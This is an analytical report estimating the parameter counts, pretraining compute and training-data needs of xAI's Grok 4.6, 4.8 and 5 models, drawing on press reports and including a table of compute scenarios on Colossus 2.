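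Grok 4.6 builds on Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes more training on engineering data and text written by other models, followed by RL on a wide range of tasks, but gives no parameter count or compute figure. Grok 4.6 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $3 and $15 for Grok 4. The lower prices could reflect a smaller model, cheaper hardware, or competition. Grok 4.7 followed in the autumn after a delay. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) links the delay to RL that penalized long answers too heavily, which made the model give up early on difficult tasks.

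The same article reports Musk's 14 September statement that Grok 4.8 had 2.5 trillion parameters and would finish training that week, before starting RL. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that he said on 10 November that it had entered RL. Either RL started almost two months late or he was describing a stage already under way. Part of the delay came from xAI's decision to rewrite its training software in C and C++.

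Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion parameters, fewer than Grok 3 or Grok 4, and its training compute is almost certainly well below the trend line. If an eighth of its parameters are active, then by the parameter formula, reaching 3.7e27 FLOP in pretraining would take about 2,000 trillion tokens, three times all the text on the indexed web. With a quarter active, it would still take about 1,000 trillion. Passing Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP is more realistic. That would take 267 trillion tokens with an eighth active or 133 trillion with a quarter, and fewer once RL is included.

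Grok 5 is the first Grok model since Grok 4 that seems likely to set a clear record. At the end of 2025, Musk planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. 新智元 reported that on 10 November he suggested it might need another two or three months. The final parameter count, the share of active parameters and the training compute are unpublished, and Musk hasn't said whether Grok 5 will be the 6-trillion-parameter or the 10-trillion-parameter model.

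Its pretraining compute can be estimated by scaling up Grok 3's, assuming the same share of parameters is active. The next table starts from 3.1e26 FLOP for Grok 3's 3 trillion parameters and shows how long the run would take on all of Colossus 2 at 40% utilization.

| Grok 5's parameters | Training tokens, compared with Grok 3 | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Days on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
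| 6 trillion | The same | 6.2e26 | 12 |
| 6 trillion | Twice as many | 1.2e27 | 24 |
| 10 trillion | The same | 1.0e27 | 20 |
| 10 trillion | 3.3 times as many | 3.4e27 | 67 |

Any of these would exceed Epoch AI's figure of 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 before RL, but none would reach the 4–5x yearly trend, which will be at about 4.7e27 to 1.1e28 FLOP by February 2027. The largest version comes closest, but it would need more than 440 trillion tokens if Grok 3 used the 133 trillion that 3e26 FLOP implies with an eighth of its parameters active. SpaceXAI plans to add 25 years of SpaceX's engineering data to the training set. That may make the model better at engineering, but it is unlikely to add hundreds of trillions of tokens. A shortage of useful text may therefore limit Grok 5's pretraining more than the supply of chips does.
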